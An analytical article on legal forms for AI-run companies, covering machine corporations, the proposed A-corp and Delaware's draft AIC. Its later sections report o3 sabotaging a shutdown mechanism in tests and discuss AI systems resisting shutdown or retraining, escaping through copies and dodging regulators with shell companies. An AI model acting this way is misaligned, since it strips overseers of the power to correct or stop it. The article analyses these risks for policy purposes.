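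Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* describes corporate personhood as a "thin" version that stops well short of the vote or free speech. The paper is right about the vote but wrong about speech in the United States, and Hoel's argument depends only on speech and money. Still, rich people already make political donations through companies whose owners are hard to trace, and an AI-run company with a human owner would add little to this practice. A company with no owner would be stranger, since its spending would represent no citizen's interests.

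*AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes Hoel and Aguirre's main scenario, in which thousands of machine corporations register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. The Marshall Islands already allows decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), whose rules and funds are run at least partly by programs on a blockchain. In the scenario, when a regulator pursues one of the companies, the group files court challenges, moves whatever assets it can to sister companies, and forms new companies to hold them. Markovic compares this to a Sybil attack, in which one person operates many fake accounts on a network, though the companies, unlike the accounts, can sue. Yampolskiy (2018) had raised a similar possibility in *Human Indignity* under the name "litigation attack".

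*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) objects that AI-run corporations pose no special problem of control, because governments create corporations and can dissolve them. This is correct for a single company, but LoPucki notes that only the place that chartered a company can dissolve it. An American court could seize a Marshall Islands company's American assets but could not dissolve the company. The regulator also has to win each case separately. If a new company costs a few hundred dollars and takes a day to form, while a court order takes months, the group can form companies faster than the state can close them.

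Asset seizures would hurt more, and the scenario seems somewhat exaggerated on this point. A business that sells to Americans needs payment processors, warehouses or web hosts, and courts can give them orders. Courts can also reverse transfers that a debtor makes to keep money from its creditors. Moving the assets every few weeks would also disrupt the group's own trade. The scenario, like Bayern's technique, is most convincing for online businesses paid in cryptocurrency.

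Fines are another weak point. Markovic reports that a machine corporation can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine, while the managers of a human-run competitor also have to consider prison. Limited liability widens the gap. Suppose that breaking a rule earns $100,000, the fine is $1 million and the chance of getting caught is 20 percent. The expected fine is $200,000, so a company with enough money to pay it obeys. A company with only $50,000 can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $10,000, far less than it would earn by breaking the rule. The threat of jail could still deter a human manager in the second case, but not software.

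Prosecutors would also have trouble with evidence. A corporation's guilt usually depends on what its employees intended, and the evidence of a machine corporation's intentions would be in logs of the AI's reasoning, possibly millions or billions of documents. Some developers are also training models to reason in ways that are harder for people to read. But human conspirators rarely write down their reasons, so readable logs would be better evidence than prosecutors normally get, and prosecutors could use AI to search them. The difficulty is serious only if the logs are unreadable, misleading or missing.

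Existing bans on AI personhood, which at least four states have, would not help much either. The bans in Idaho and Utah, which Liebman (2026) examines in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, stop courts and agencies from recognizing AI as a legal person. A machine corporation, like Bayern's LLC, would not need that recognition.

### One human in control

Hoel and Aguirre's central remedy is a rule that at least one person whom officials can identify must have real control of each company and answer for its conduct, whether the company was formed in the jurisdiction or only operates there. Including companies that operate there matters because a rule limited to locally chartered companies would miss those chartered elsewhere, such as in the Marshall Islands.

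They would support the rule with other measures. A national registry would give each AI agent an identifier, like a license plate, linking it to a human supervisor. The law would forbid AI reasoning that people cannot read, and developers who built opaque agents would bear more of the liability for harm. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, could update its standards against money laundering to cut machine corporations off from banks. The last measure looks the most practical, because banks already check the humans behind their customers.

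In one respect, the main rule would only restore an old assumption of company law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that responsibility for a corporation's acts ultimately rests with identifiable humans. It cites Australia's Corporations Act, which defines officers to include anyone who takes part in the corporation's decisions or can significantly affect its finances. That definition covers a human who runs the company from behind a nominee, but it covers nobody when only software is behind the nominee.

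Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre have not worked out how far one jurisdiction could go in restricting companies formed elsewhere, or how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. These problems are very close to LoPucki's reasons for thinking reform would fail. A paid stand-in would satisfy any rule that required only a name, so an effective rule would have to require "real control", which is hard to test. The co-founders of Andon Labs would surely pass, since they can dismiss Luna and have stepped in before. It is harder to judge someone who has the power to overrule an AI but never looks at its decisions. Accepting that person would permit almost any degree of automation, while requiring regular review would leave officials needing a way to check that it takes place.

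Serious punishment might discourage some of the stand-ins. A person who risked prison for a company's crimes would want to know what it was doing, or would charge a high fee to serve without knowing. Either response would raise the cost of each additional company. But the rule, as Markovic describes it, requires a human for each company without limiting how many companies one human may answer for.

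California already has a narrower rule, AB 316. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape a claim for harm by arguing that the AI acted on its own. This makes LoPucki's founder, who launches the software and walks away, easier to sue. It does not help a victim who cannot find the founder, or make criminal intent easier to prove.

Some scholars think these remedies take the wrong approach. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that giving AI systems some rights could make humans safer.

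### What AI adds to the shell company

Human criminals already do most of what LoPucki, Hoel and Aguirre fear. A shell company has no real operations and exists to hold assets or to act as an intermediary between its controller and others. LoPucki's own article contains some of the best evidence of how easily people can obtain one. The political scientist J.C. Sharman and colleagues sent 7,462 requests for anonymous incorporation to 3,773 firms that form companies, in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all. In an earlier trial, Sharman obtained a Nevada corporation with a nominee director and nominee shareholders. The corporation opened an account at one of the five largest American banks with a scanned driver's license that showed an out-of-date address.

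LoPucki uses these results to show that algorithmic entities could hide. The results also support Bayern, because they show that a human criminal could already get anonymity, limited liability and a bank account without AI. The danger from AI therefore has to be something beyond these three things.

LoPucki puts most stress on the lack of a human to imprison, but this matters for fewer crimes than he suggests. Most crime is for profit, and somebody has to receive the profit. He notes that a founder could program an algorithmic entity to pay its surplus back to the founder. Investigators could then follow the money to a human, as they do now. A founder who takes nothing leaves no such trail, but few criminals would give up the money, and those who want it would do better to keep ownership of an AI-run company and hide behind an ordinary shell. A company with no human behind it makes more sense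 for terrorism, malice or a misguided experiment. These are rarer, though one terrorist could do far more harm than many fraudsters.

The absence of a human also changes what investigators find at the end of their search. LoPucki cites a study of corruption cases in which front men usually confessed once the police came for them. Such a confession ordinarily leads to whoever gave the orders, but in an algorithmic entity it leads to an account that sends instructions. Civil courts face a similar problem. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) says that corporate decisions can ultimately be traced to human agents and shareholders. Judges can "pierce the veil", making owners pay when they have used a company for fraud. If the company has no owner, a judge can reach only its own assets and perhaps those of its sister companies. However, investigators who find the software can copy it and study how it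 behaves, which they cannot do with a suspect who refuses to talk.

AI makes a larger difference to how much work a shell company can do. Someone who owns a thousand shells today mostly leaves them idle, because running a thousand real businesses would take thousands of employees, any of whom might talk. With AI agents, each shell could have its own website, suppliers, customers and lawsuits. The shells would probably also be harder to detect, since a lack of visible business is one sign that a company is a front. A human owner can do all this while staying in control, gains as much from the cheap labor as an algorithmic entity would, and can satisfy a rule that each company name one human in control.

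Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank identifies two further effects of cheap copying in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Owners can split one activity among many companies that each hold very little money, and a minimum capital requirement for every company then loses its force. Zucca finds that even companies that each contain a few units of the activity keep most of the protection from liability. Human owners have long used this method, as when taxi firms put each cab or two in a separate company so that a crash victim could claim against only those cabs. AI lowers the cost of running the extra companies.

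The other effect has no close parallel among human shell companies. If many companies run on the same model, a single defect can make them all cause harm at once. Human managers make different mistakes at different times, so an insurer can cover the losses of a few companies from the premiums of the rest. That kind of insurance stops working if a thousand copies of one model make the same mistake in the same week. Zucca concludes that the incentives of the model's developer then matter most, but under current liability rules the developer bears only a small fraction of the harm. A human in charge of one of the companies could switch off its AI after the damage appeared, but could not repair the model that the others were using.

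## The view that AI-run companies should have a legal form of their own

Some scholars want AI systems to do business through companies designed for them. LoPucki, Hoel and Aguirre see the company as something for AI to hide behind, but these scholars think it could be the best way to hold AI to account. A court can only fine or shut down something it can identify, and it is very hard to identify software that copies itself, works in groups and disappears when its task is done. A company has a registered name and property that a court can seize.

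*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo et al., 2025) treats legal status as an "addressable bundle of obligations" that lawmakers can attach to an AI when this helps people settle disputes with one another. So the argument for a separate legal form does not require AI to be conscious or to deserve anything.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal, which would create an "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) describes it as "Owned by humans, run by AIs". An A-corp is not an algorithmic entity in LoPucki's sense, because its human owners can close it and take back the money.

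### Which AI did it?

Arbel and colleagues begin with an imagined case set in 2030. Someone accepts an AI agent's offer to speed up their home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on another developer's model, and sends out small, cheap agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household has been using a defense contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, the other systems all report that they followed their instructions, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

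"Thin" identity, as Arbel and colleagues call it, means tying each act of an AI to a human, much as banks must know who their customers are. This is difficult because everyone who uses AI agents has some reason to make them hard to trace, and starting another copy of a model is far easier than stealing an identity or forming a company.

Establishing "thick" identity means working out which AI systems belong together as one agent with a stable set of goals. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs this because holding humans responsible is not enough. The human may be abroad or bankrupt, or may have taken all reasonable care and still not foreseen what the agent would do. If a Walmart employee murders people, the law can punish the employee and not only Walmart. Arbel and colleagues want a similar option for AI, with penalties that make harmful behavior a poor way for an AI to reach its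 goals. They assume that AI systems adjust their behavior in response to penalties, not that they feel fear or pain.

Penalties have to fall on the right agent, and Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with twins called Anna and Betty. Suppose Anna gets the blame whenever either of them does wrong, and Betty does not care what happens to Anna. Punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to tell them apart. Suppose instead that both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants. Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes and give her own money to Betty before a court can take it, so the law has to treat the twins as one agent and punish both.

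### How an A-corp would work

The founder of an A-corp would have to disclose its human owners, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was on the public record, as with land. The A-corp would have the usual powers of a company, and by default its owners would have limited liability.

The owners would give a digital key to an AI manager. Anything signed with the key would count as an act of the company, and nothing else would. The manager could also issue tokens that carry narrower powers, such as letting a copy of the AI inspect network settings or spend up to $100. A national register would hold the public half of each key, so that a bank or supplier could check a signature in a fraction of a second, as a browser checks that a website is genuine. In the home internet case, investigators would find the token that approved the connection, trace it to the company that issued it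 and look up the owner.

If Andon Market were an A-corp, Luna could sign the lease, and the landlord could check its spending limit and the names of the owners. Given the size of the rent, the landlord would probably still want a guarantee from Andon Labs.

Arbel and colleagues expect many businesses to prefer dealing with registered A-corps, but they don't think this preference will be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it, and a money launderer would prefer an untraceable partner. They therefore want the law to eventually require AI agents to act through an A-corp whenever they take significant actions in public. Businesses would have to check the agents' credentials and might share liability for any harm if they didn't.

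*From Slaves to Synths?* objects that AI does not need a new kind of legal person to take part in commerce, since electronic agents already make trades on people's behalf. It also warns that humans could hide behind "synthetic fronts". The disclosure rule partly addresses that risk, because an A-corp would reveal more about its owners than an ordinary LLC does.

Limited liability is harder to defend. It would usually protect the owner of an A-corp from mistakes that someone using an AI agent in their own name might have to pay for. Arbel and colleagues reply that making people pay for harm they could not have prevented deters nothing. This may be true of how carefully people supervise their agents, but someone who has to pay for every accident still has a reason to run fewer agents.

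### Sharing control of a company

The register would show which humans own an A-corp, but not whether the AI systems inside it have the same goals. Nobody can yet read a model's goals reliably from its code. Arbel and colleagues think nobody will need to, because the AI systems will sort themselves into A-corps by goal.

The argument is that an AI needs resources to pursue any goal and computing power to run at all. If AI systems can hold money and computing power only through A-corps, whoever has a company's main key controls everything the AIs inside it need. A manager that shared the key with an AI with different goals could lose all of this, and no court would help, because the law would recognize only the company and not the AIs within it. So the manager will share full control only with AIs it is confident have the same goals.

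Other AIs can still work for the company under tokens that grant them limited powers. Suppose one copy of a model has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the key, it might let the other copy research taxis to the airport, and give it more power if it proves reliable. In return, it could let the other copy use some of the company's resources for its own goals.

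Managers will sometimes trust the wrong AI. The manager and that AI will then race to spend the company's money on their different goals until it runs out. Arbel and colleagues expect such companies to die out, leaving companies that each behave like a single agent. Fining one of the remaining companies would be effective because the AIs in control would have less money to spend on their goals.

This explains why AIs with different goals would avoid sharing a company, but not why AIs with the same goals would stay in one. If they spread across several companies, penalties can fail, as the example of the twins shows. A thousand copies with the same goal could run a thousand A-corps, and a fine that took everything one A-corp owned would cost the group very little.

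Arbel and colleagues address this only in a footnote. They say that registering and funding each new company costs money, and that splitting up would make the work harder. They point out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers.

These reasons are weaker for AI. Registration is cheap at present, and funding is an obstacle only if each company needs new money. Dividing $100,000 among a hundred companies takes no more capital than keeping it in one. Subsidiaries are a nuisance largely because people have to keep separate accounts and contracts for each, and AI can do that work cheaply. An owner also doesn't need millions of companies to avoid liability. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case that Arbel and colleagues cite on another point, the owner had divided a taxi fleet among only ten companies, and the court refused to hold him personally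 liable on the facts the injured pedestrian had alleged.

Competition could also make the problem worse, because it favors companies that keep their money, whether or not they obey the law. If groups of AIs can avoid paying for harm by splitting their business among many companies, those that do will tend to outlast the others. Reputation limits this somewhat, because a new company has none and careful customers will avoid a company that could not pay damages. But that does not protect people who never chose to deal with the company.

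An accurate ownership register would help more. If it showed that one person owned all thousand companies, a court could treat them as one business. Arbel and colleagues want judges to be quick to set aside limited liability when owners abuse it. But they propose no limit on how many A-corps one person may own, and an owner could hide the connection by registering a nominee. The court would also have to reach the money before the group moved it to a sister company, as Anna does for Betty. Arbel and colleagues list "criminal evasion through identity-switching" among the objections they intend to answer, but none of their three replies addresses it.

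Human ownership can also make fines less of a deterrent to an AI. A fine sets back an AI whose only goal is to run a profitable shop, whoever owns the shop. But an AI may have goals that its owner does not share, and Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that the owner could then take all the money out as dividends and close the company. They suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might prefer to pay the AI a kind of salary by letting it use some of the assets as it likes. An AI that expects no such salary has less to lose from a fine.

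### Contracts and property as reasons to keep the peace

Two of the three people who proposed the A-corp had already argued that AI systems should be able to keep what they earn. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider future systems that can carry out long-term plans at least as well as people can, and whose goals differ from people's. Under current law, the owner of such a system can switch it off or retrain it at any time, so the system has reason to resist. They argue that humans and the AI system would then each do best by disabling the other first.

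A peace treaty would not solve this, because if one side destroyed the other, no court would be left to enforce it. Courts can enforce small deals, though. An AI might design a vaccine, for example, in return for some computing time. Salib and Goldstein model such deals as a game between a buyer and a seller, with these payoffs:

| What happens | No enforceable contract (buyer, seller) | Enforceable contract (buyer, seller) |
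|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays, seller delivers | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Buyer pays, seller does not deliver | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Seller delivers, buyer does not pay | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Neither does anything | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without a contract, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so no trade takes place and each gets a payoff of 1. A contract makes a side that cheats pay damages, so each does better by keeping its promise.

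Salib and Goldstein then let either side attack instead of trading. Attacking an opponent that has not attacked is worth 5,000, but it ends all future trade. Each trade is worth 3, so 1,667 trades are worth more than one attack. A side that expects to keep trading for long enough therefore does better by not attacking. The AI also needs property rights, because it gains nothing from a contract if its owner can seize the proceeds.

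The numbers are illustrative, but the result depends on the parties being patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than immediate ones, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. This is too optimistic, because if each trade is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before, even an endless series has a limited total value. Here the total exceeds 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06 percent per trade. Parties could easily meet this condition if they trade many times a day, but not if they trade once a year. Salib and Goldstein recognize that even patient parties will keep the peace only if each expects the other to do so.

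Corporations already have the right to make contracts and own property, so a company would be a convenient way to extend those rights to AI. But the human owner of an A-corp can take its earnings, which is the problem that property rights for AI were supposed to solve. An algorithmic entity would suit this argument better because it has no owner. However, it would also give up thin identity, because no human would answer for the harm it did. It is hard to see how one legal form could fully protect an AI's earnings and also keep a human fully accountable.

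Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to reproduce, because software is so easy to copy that AIs could soon far outnumber people. If many copies coordinated, they might no longer have enough reason to cooperate with humans. Arbel and colleagues, by contrast, welcome "a great many A-corps", because companies that profit from trade would have a reason to help stop any AI that turned against people.

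These views are compatible if the many companies have different goals. But a thousand A-corps run by coordinated copies would be much like the population that Salib and Goldstein fear, and each copy would have its own bank account. Cheap founding could therefore undermine both arguments. Arbel and colleagues also argue that an escaped copy could do little without computing power, and compare it to DNA in a test tube. If they are right and the law made A-corps compulsory, controlling who may found one would also be a way to limit which copies can act.

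### The state's power to dissolve

In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon respond to the fear that rights for AI would make it illegal to turn off a dangerous system. They argue that a state can dissolve an AI-run corporation because the state created it, whereas it must recognize the basic rights of natural persons, such as humans.

Most of Alexander and Simon's paper concerns AI systems that might someday qualify as natural persons. They argue that the law could require an off-switch even for these systems, if the switch suspended the system and saved its state. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify.

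The argument about corporations is legally convincing, but closing a company does not necessarily stop the AI that runs it. When a state dissolves a solvent company, the company stops trading, pays its creditors and returns what is left to its owners. The software is unaffected, so the owners could put the money into a new company the next day and give the same AI control of it.

Arbel and colleagues partly avoid this problem by redefining survival. In their account, an AI agent survives as long as its A-corp keeps its property, reputation and contracts, so dissolving the company shuts the agent down even if a copy of the model still exists. They admit that this account is incomplete, because an AI might care about its own existence apart from the company's. An AI might also care only about results, in which case it would lose little from dissolution if another company could achieve them.

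Arbel and colleagues describe tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more when the prompt stated that they were the only copy and would never run again. This suggests that a model with copies elsewhere may resist shutdown less. But the prompt also made the shutdown sound more final, which could explain the result by itself, and o3 is now an old model.

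Dissolution would be more effective combined with other measures. If the state also confiscated the company's assets, the owners would have to find new money. It could bar the owners from founding another company, much as British courts can ban someone from being a company director for up to 15 years. If sellers of computing power could deal only with registered A-corps, the state could also refuse to register a replacement, which might do more to stop the AI than dissolving the company did. However, the registrar would have to recognize the same AI when it returned with a new owner and a new key, and the proposed register would record owners and keys but not goals.

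### Companies within companies

Some proposals use existing company forms and deliberately create extra entities. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes that AI systems work through operating companies, each limited to a stated purpose, under a holding company that humans control. The humans could reverse the arrangement if it went badly. A pilot using limited companies in the European Union is in development.

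Brensing also describes a 2025 proposal by Okuno and Okuno based on the series LLC, an American form that can be divided into separate compartments called series. A master LLC would manage the AI model, and each use of the model would have its own series, with its own assets and debts. A business with fifty uses for a model would have fifty series, and someone harmed by one of them could not normally claim the assets of the other forty-nine. This protects the rest of the business from a single failure, but it also limits how much injured people can recover, much as dividing a taxi fleet among separate companies does.

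Brensing's version would better preserve the incentive to avoid harm, because it makes the holding company ultimately liable. If victims can claim against the holding company and it has enough money to pay, its owners gain little by splitting the business into more operating companies. The number of companies then matters much less for deterrence.

If limited liability works badly, Arbel and colleagues would consider a similar rule, making the owners of A-corps liable for all of their companies' debts. Founding extra companies would then no longer protect an owner's money. But limited liability is also the main incentive they offer for adopting the A-corp voluntarily, so without it, adoption would depend much more on a legal requirement.

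## Do the new company laws remove the human?

The A-corp exists only in academic articles, but some legislatures have written laws for companies that software manages. Wyoming passed one in 2021, and Delaware and Argentina each produced a proposal in 2026. None of the three would create an algorithmic entity in LoPucki's sense, because each keeps a person or company in a legal role behind the software, though they differ in how much that person or company has to do. Delaware's draft, the most detailed, requires a human whom officials can reach but doesn't require anyone to supervise the AI.

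### Wyoming's change of mind

A typical DAO pools cryptocurrency from many people and spends it by vote. Smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain, count the votes and move the money. The earliest DAOs had no legal form, so a court could treat every participant as a partner and hold each one liable for the group's debts. Wyoming offered limited liability by making the DAO a kind of LLC.

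The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement* (2021) let a founder choose between a DAO managed by its members and one that was "algorithmically managed". The smart contract managed the second kind unless the company's papers provided otherwise. Every DAO needed at least one member, but the founder did not have to be one, and the act did not require any member to be human.

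Members of an algorithmically managed DAO had little power, and by default they owed the company no duty of loyalty or care. They could leave only on the terms in the code or the company's papers, and they could not have the company dissolved for failing to return their investment. A majority of members could vote to dissolve a member-managed DAO, but the act gave no such vote to members of an algorithmically managed one. An algorithmically managed DAO ended when its fixed term ran out, when an event named in the code or the papers occurred, when it had done nothing for a year, or when the secretary of state ordered it dissolved because it no longer had a lawful purpose. If the code conflicted with the articles of organization (the founding document filed with the state), the code prevailed on almost everything.

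So a company whose program kept trading lawfully might have continued against its members' wishes. But Wyoming's general LLC law also applied wherever it was consistent with the DAO act, and a court might have found that it let the members close the company together.

The act allowed an algorithmically managed DAO to form only if its smart contracts could be updated, which seems to rule out LoPucki's case of a creator who can no longer modify the program. But it did not specify who had to hold the power to update them, and a founder could presumably have given that power to another program. The company also had to identify the smart contracts publicly in its articles and amend the articles whenever the code changed.

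Wyoming has since dropped the algorithmic option. Wyoming Statutes *§ 17-31-109* now vests a DAO's management in "its members or the members and any applicable smart contracts." Software can share in management but can't have all of it, and every smart contract a DAO uses must now be updatable.

This puts an owner back into management, but the owner need not be human, because an LLC can be a member. The rule also sets no minimum for what the members must decide, so a sole member that approves whatever the code produces would seem to comply.

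Neither version was written with AI agents in mind. The 2021 act defines a smart contract as code that executes the terms of an agreement, for example by holding an asset or counting votes. Luna's choice of greeting cards doesn't easily fit that definition. A founder could write a smart contract that releases money whenever an AI requests it. The AI would then control the spending, but under the law the smart contract would still be what shares management with the members.

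Vermont passed a law in 2018, before Wyoming, that lets an ordinary LLC put some or all of its governance on a blockchain. Tennessee and the Marshall Islands followed Wyoming's original model in 2022 and allowed management by code. Utah in 2023 and New Hampshire in 2024 wrote separate DAO statutes with technical conditions, such as a public blockchain and open-source code. All of these laws concern blockchain software. Quinn notes that Delaware's proposal is unusual because it would specifically allow AI agents to manage companies.

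### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware's plan began in the state's Artificial Intelligence Commission, an advisory body. According to the Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), a subcommittee under Patrick Callahan was working on a way to test AI agents in corporate governance, and Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez had formed a separate group to consider how the test might work. Spotlight Delaware, a local news outlet, published the resulting bill. It also reported that in April 2026 the billionaire Mark Cuban posted that some state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a stablecoin, and that Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" with a link to the initiative.

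The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, dated June 2, 2026, would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. It would allow AICs only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state can suspend some rules for the firms taking part.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue for the AIC in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. They think a ban would fail, and that a legal form would make an AI's conduct traceable and give its victims someone to sue. John Nay runs Norm Ai, the startup leading the state's partnership with industry on the project, and had argued in 2023 that the law of several states does not clearly stop an AI from running a company with no human in charge. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that both have a stake in the program,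 since Patibanda-Sanchez would run it and Nay founded the firm building it.

Their argument about having someone to sue is weaker than it looks, because people harmed by an AI agent can usually already sue whoever was using it. If the AI operates inside an ordinary LLC, there is already a company to sue. Callahan told Spotlight Delaware that nobody is clearly accountable when AI agents' transactions go wrong. That may be true of anonymous agents, but their operators are the least likely to apply for a supervised trial. For the firms that would apply, the new form mostly adds protection from liability, along with records and disclosures for the people they deal with.

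### Where the human would be

An AIC would have exactly one member. The draft's definition of a member includes individuals, and Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe the member as "a person or an entity". During the trial, however, the applicant would have to become the member, and only an entity organized under Delaware law could apply. The draft's definition of "entity" excludes individuals, so a human could own an AIC only through another company, at least until the trial ended.

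The required human is the "member representative", an individual whom the member designates to act for it. The registered agent must have this person's name and contact details, and anyone who takes the position consents to being sued in Delaware's courts over the company's business. The draft does not require the representative to understand the AI, read its records, approve anything it does, or hold any particular office in the company that owns the AIC. The application must separately name an individual as a point of contact for the state, who could presumably be the same person.

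The manager, by contrast, must be an AI agent, which the draft defines as software that acts "without routine human supervision or intervention". If the AIC loses its manager, the member must run the business itself until it finds a replacement, which it must do within 30 days. If the company goes 30 days without an AI agent, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, can dissolve it. Unlike an ordinary company, then, an AIC would risk being closed if it replaced its software with a person for that long.

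Andon Market might not qualify, since staff at Andon Labs reportedly approve Luna's larger purchases. Its three-year lease is also longer than the 24-month limit on tests, so the applicant would have to explain who would pay the rent afterward. The draft allows tests only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity. Read literally, this would let Luna sell candles to a hotel but not to a person who walked into the shop. This may be a drafting mistake, because other parts of the bill provide for consumer complaints.

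The AI could sign contracts, hold property for the company and decide to pay profits to the member, provided enough capital remained. It would have to document each action in a signed record. *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, from The Innovation Attorney, a newsletter and podcast on legal technology, argues that a contract would bind the company only if the AI's compliance system could prove that the AI had acted within its authority. That seems too strict, because the draft makes the manager an agent of the company and leaves gaps to general legal principles. Under those principles, a company is often bound if the other side reasonably believed that its agent had authority. The signed records would still matter a great deal in a dispute.

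The bill's text allows only the member, who owns the company, to bring a case in the company's name to enforce its rights. Yet Zeberkiewicz, the bill's principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file lawsuits, and Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC could sue "at the agent's direction".

The member also has every power that LoPucki's founder gives up. It can retrain the AI, replace it or dissolve the company at any time, and it must swear that it has the technical ability to terminate the AI. An AIC with no member dissolves at once, and the operating agreement cannot change this, which rules out the memberless structure that Bayern proposed for LLCs. One AIC may not be the member of another, so two AICs could not own each other. An ordinary LLC could still own an AIC, and the draft does not bar an LLC that has no human behind it, so the committee that reviews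 applications would have to catch such cases.

The table compares the two American texts. For Wyoming, it shows the events listed in the 2021 act that end a company, and the charges that apply to any Wyoming LLC.

| | Wyoming DAO | Delaware AIC (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | Any person, who need not become a member | A Delaware entity with a state committee's approval |
| Owner | One or more members, possibly companies | One member, but not another AIC |
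| Manager | At first members or a smart contract; now members, with or without smart contracts | An AI agent |
| Named human | None in the DAO act | A representative of the member |
| Owner's liability | Limited | Limited while the company has enough capital, with exceptions |
| What ends it | End of term, an event in the code or papers, a year of inactivity, a state order, or a vote if members manage it | The member's decision, loss of the member, a court or state order, or the operating agreement |
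| State charges | $100 to form, at least $60 a year | $1,000 a year; application and filing fees not yet set |

### Who pays when the AI does harm

Zeberkiewicz describes protection from liability as the main incentive for joining the trial and compares it to the protection any LLC offers. A person or firm that uses an agent is normally liable for harm the agent causes while doing its job. The draft's protection is broader than an LLC's because a member would not be liable on that ground as long as the AIC had adequate capital at the time.

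To have adequate capital, a company must be able to pay its debts as they fall due, and its assets must exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount that the Secretary of State will choose. It must also hold at least that minimum in cash or something close to it. If the minimum were $50,000, an AIC that owed $200,000 would need assets of more than $250,000, including at least $50,000 in that form.

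The shield does not protect a member that uses the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or that lets it trade outside its stated purpose when the member knew or should have known it was doing so. "Willful" is broader than usual here and includes violations that the member should have known were of a prohibited kind. But the member must have *used* the company to break the law. If the AI broke the law on its own initiative while pursuing an approved purpose, the member would probably keep its protection. TechSpot reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considers the shield too generous and not well justified.

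Another part of the bill could make the shield much weaker than Baker fears. The member must keep adding money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and the company's creditors may enforce this duty. Suppose the AIC with $200,000 of debts has assets of $260,000, and its AI then causes $400,000 of damage. With liabilities of $600,000, it would need assets of more than $650,000. The member would have to pay in over $390,000, nearly the full cost of the damage.

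The bill also provides that a member is not liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely because it is the member. The member could cite that sentence against a victim's claim, and the victim could reply that the duty to add capital is a separate obligation, which the bill expressly lets creditors enforce. The victim has the better reading to the extent that the capital rules would otherwise give creditors almost nothing to enforce, but the draft does not settle this question, which has the most money at stake.

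The member is itself a company, so its human owners have limited liability too, whatever the member owes. The applicant must show that it has adequate capital of its own, which should keep out empty shell companies at the start, but the draft does not clearly require it to maintain adequate capital afterwards.

The bill deals more firmly with intent, which Hoel and Aguirre expect to be a serious problem for prosecutors. A court would presume that the AI intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. It would also presume that the company knew whatever the AI had stored or could work out from its training. The company would have to disprove these presumptions, so a victim would not need to search millions of pages of the AI's reasoning.

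The member owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care, whereas under Wyoming's default rules members owe almost none. A judge might read the duty of care as requiring the member to monitor the AI. But only the member may sue to enforce the company's rights, so while the company is trading, the member would have to sue itself. If the company later fails, a receiver appointed by a court to take it over might bring the claim.

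### A cap without a number

The Delaware General Assembly draft sets no limit on the number of AICs, but a committee would have to approve each one. The committee would have ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice or their stand-ins, and six would have to vote in favor. Applicants would have to apply separately for each innovation they want to test, and each approval would allow them to create one AIC. The committee would normally have 30 days to decide and could take 30 more, and nobody could appeal a refusal.

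Requiring committee approval limits the number of companies far more than any fee would. A committee that met every week and approved five applications each time would admit about 650 companies during the program's 30 months. Someone can form a thousand ordinary Delaware LLCs without having to persuade anyone to approve them.

The capital rule would also make it harder to found AICs in large numbers. At a minimum of $50,000 each, a thousand AICs would tie up $50 million in cash. Their annual tax would total $1 million, compared with $300,000 for a thousand LLCs. Registered agents would also be harder to find. Founders could not act as their own agents in the usual way, because an AIC's agent must already serve more than 50 other entities and keep a staffed office in Delaware.

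Most of this restraint is temporary. Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission that the state wants to move the AIC from the sandbox into permanent law if the test goes well. The committee would then presumably lose its role, leaving only the capital rule and the tax. She also said a new kind of entity would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues". But 20,000 AICs paying $1,000 a year each would bring in $20 million, only about 1 percent of the more than $2 billion Delaware already collects from companies, so the new form would matter to the budget only if there were a great many of them.

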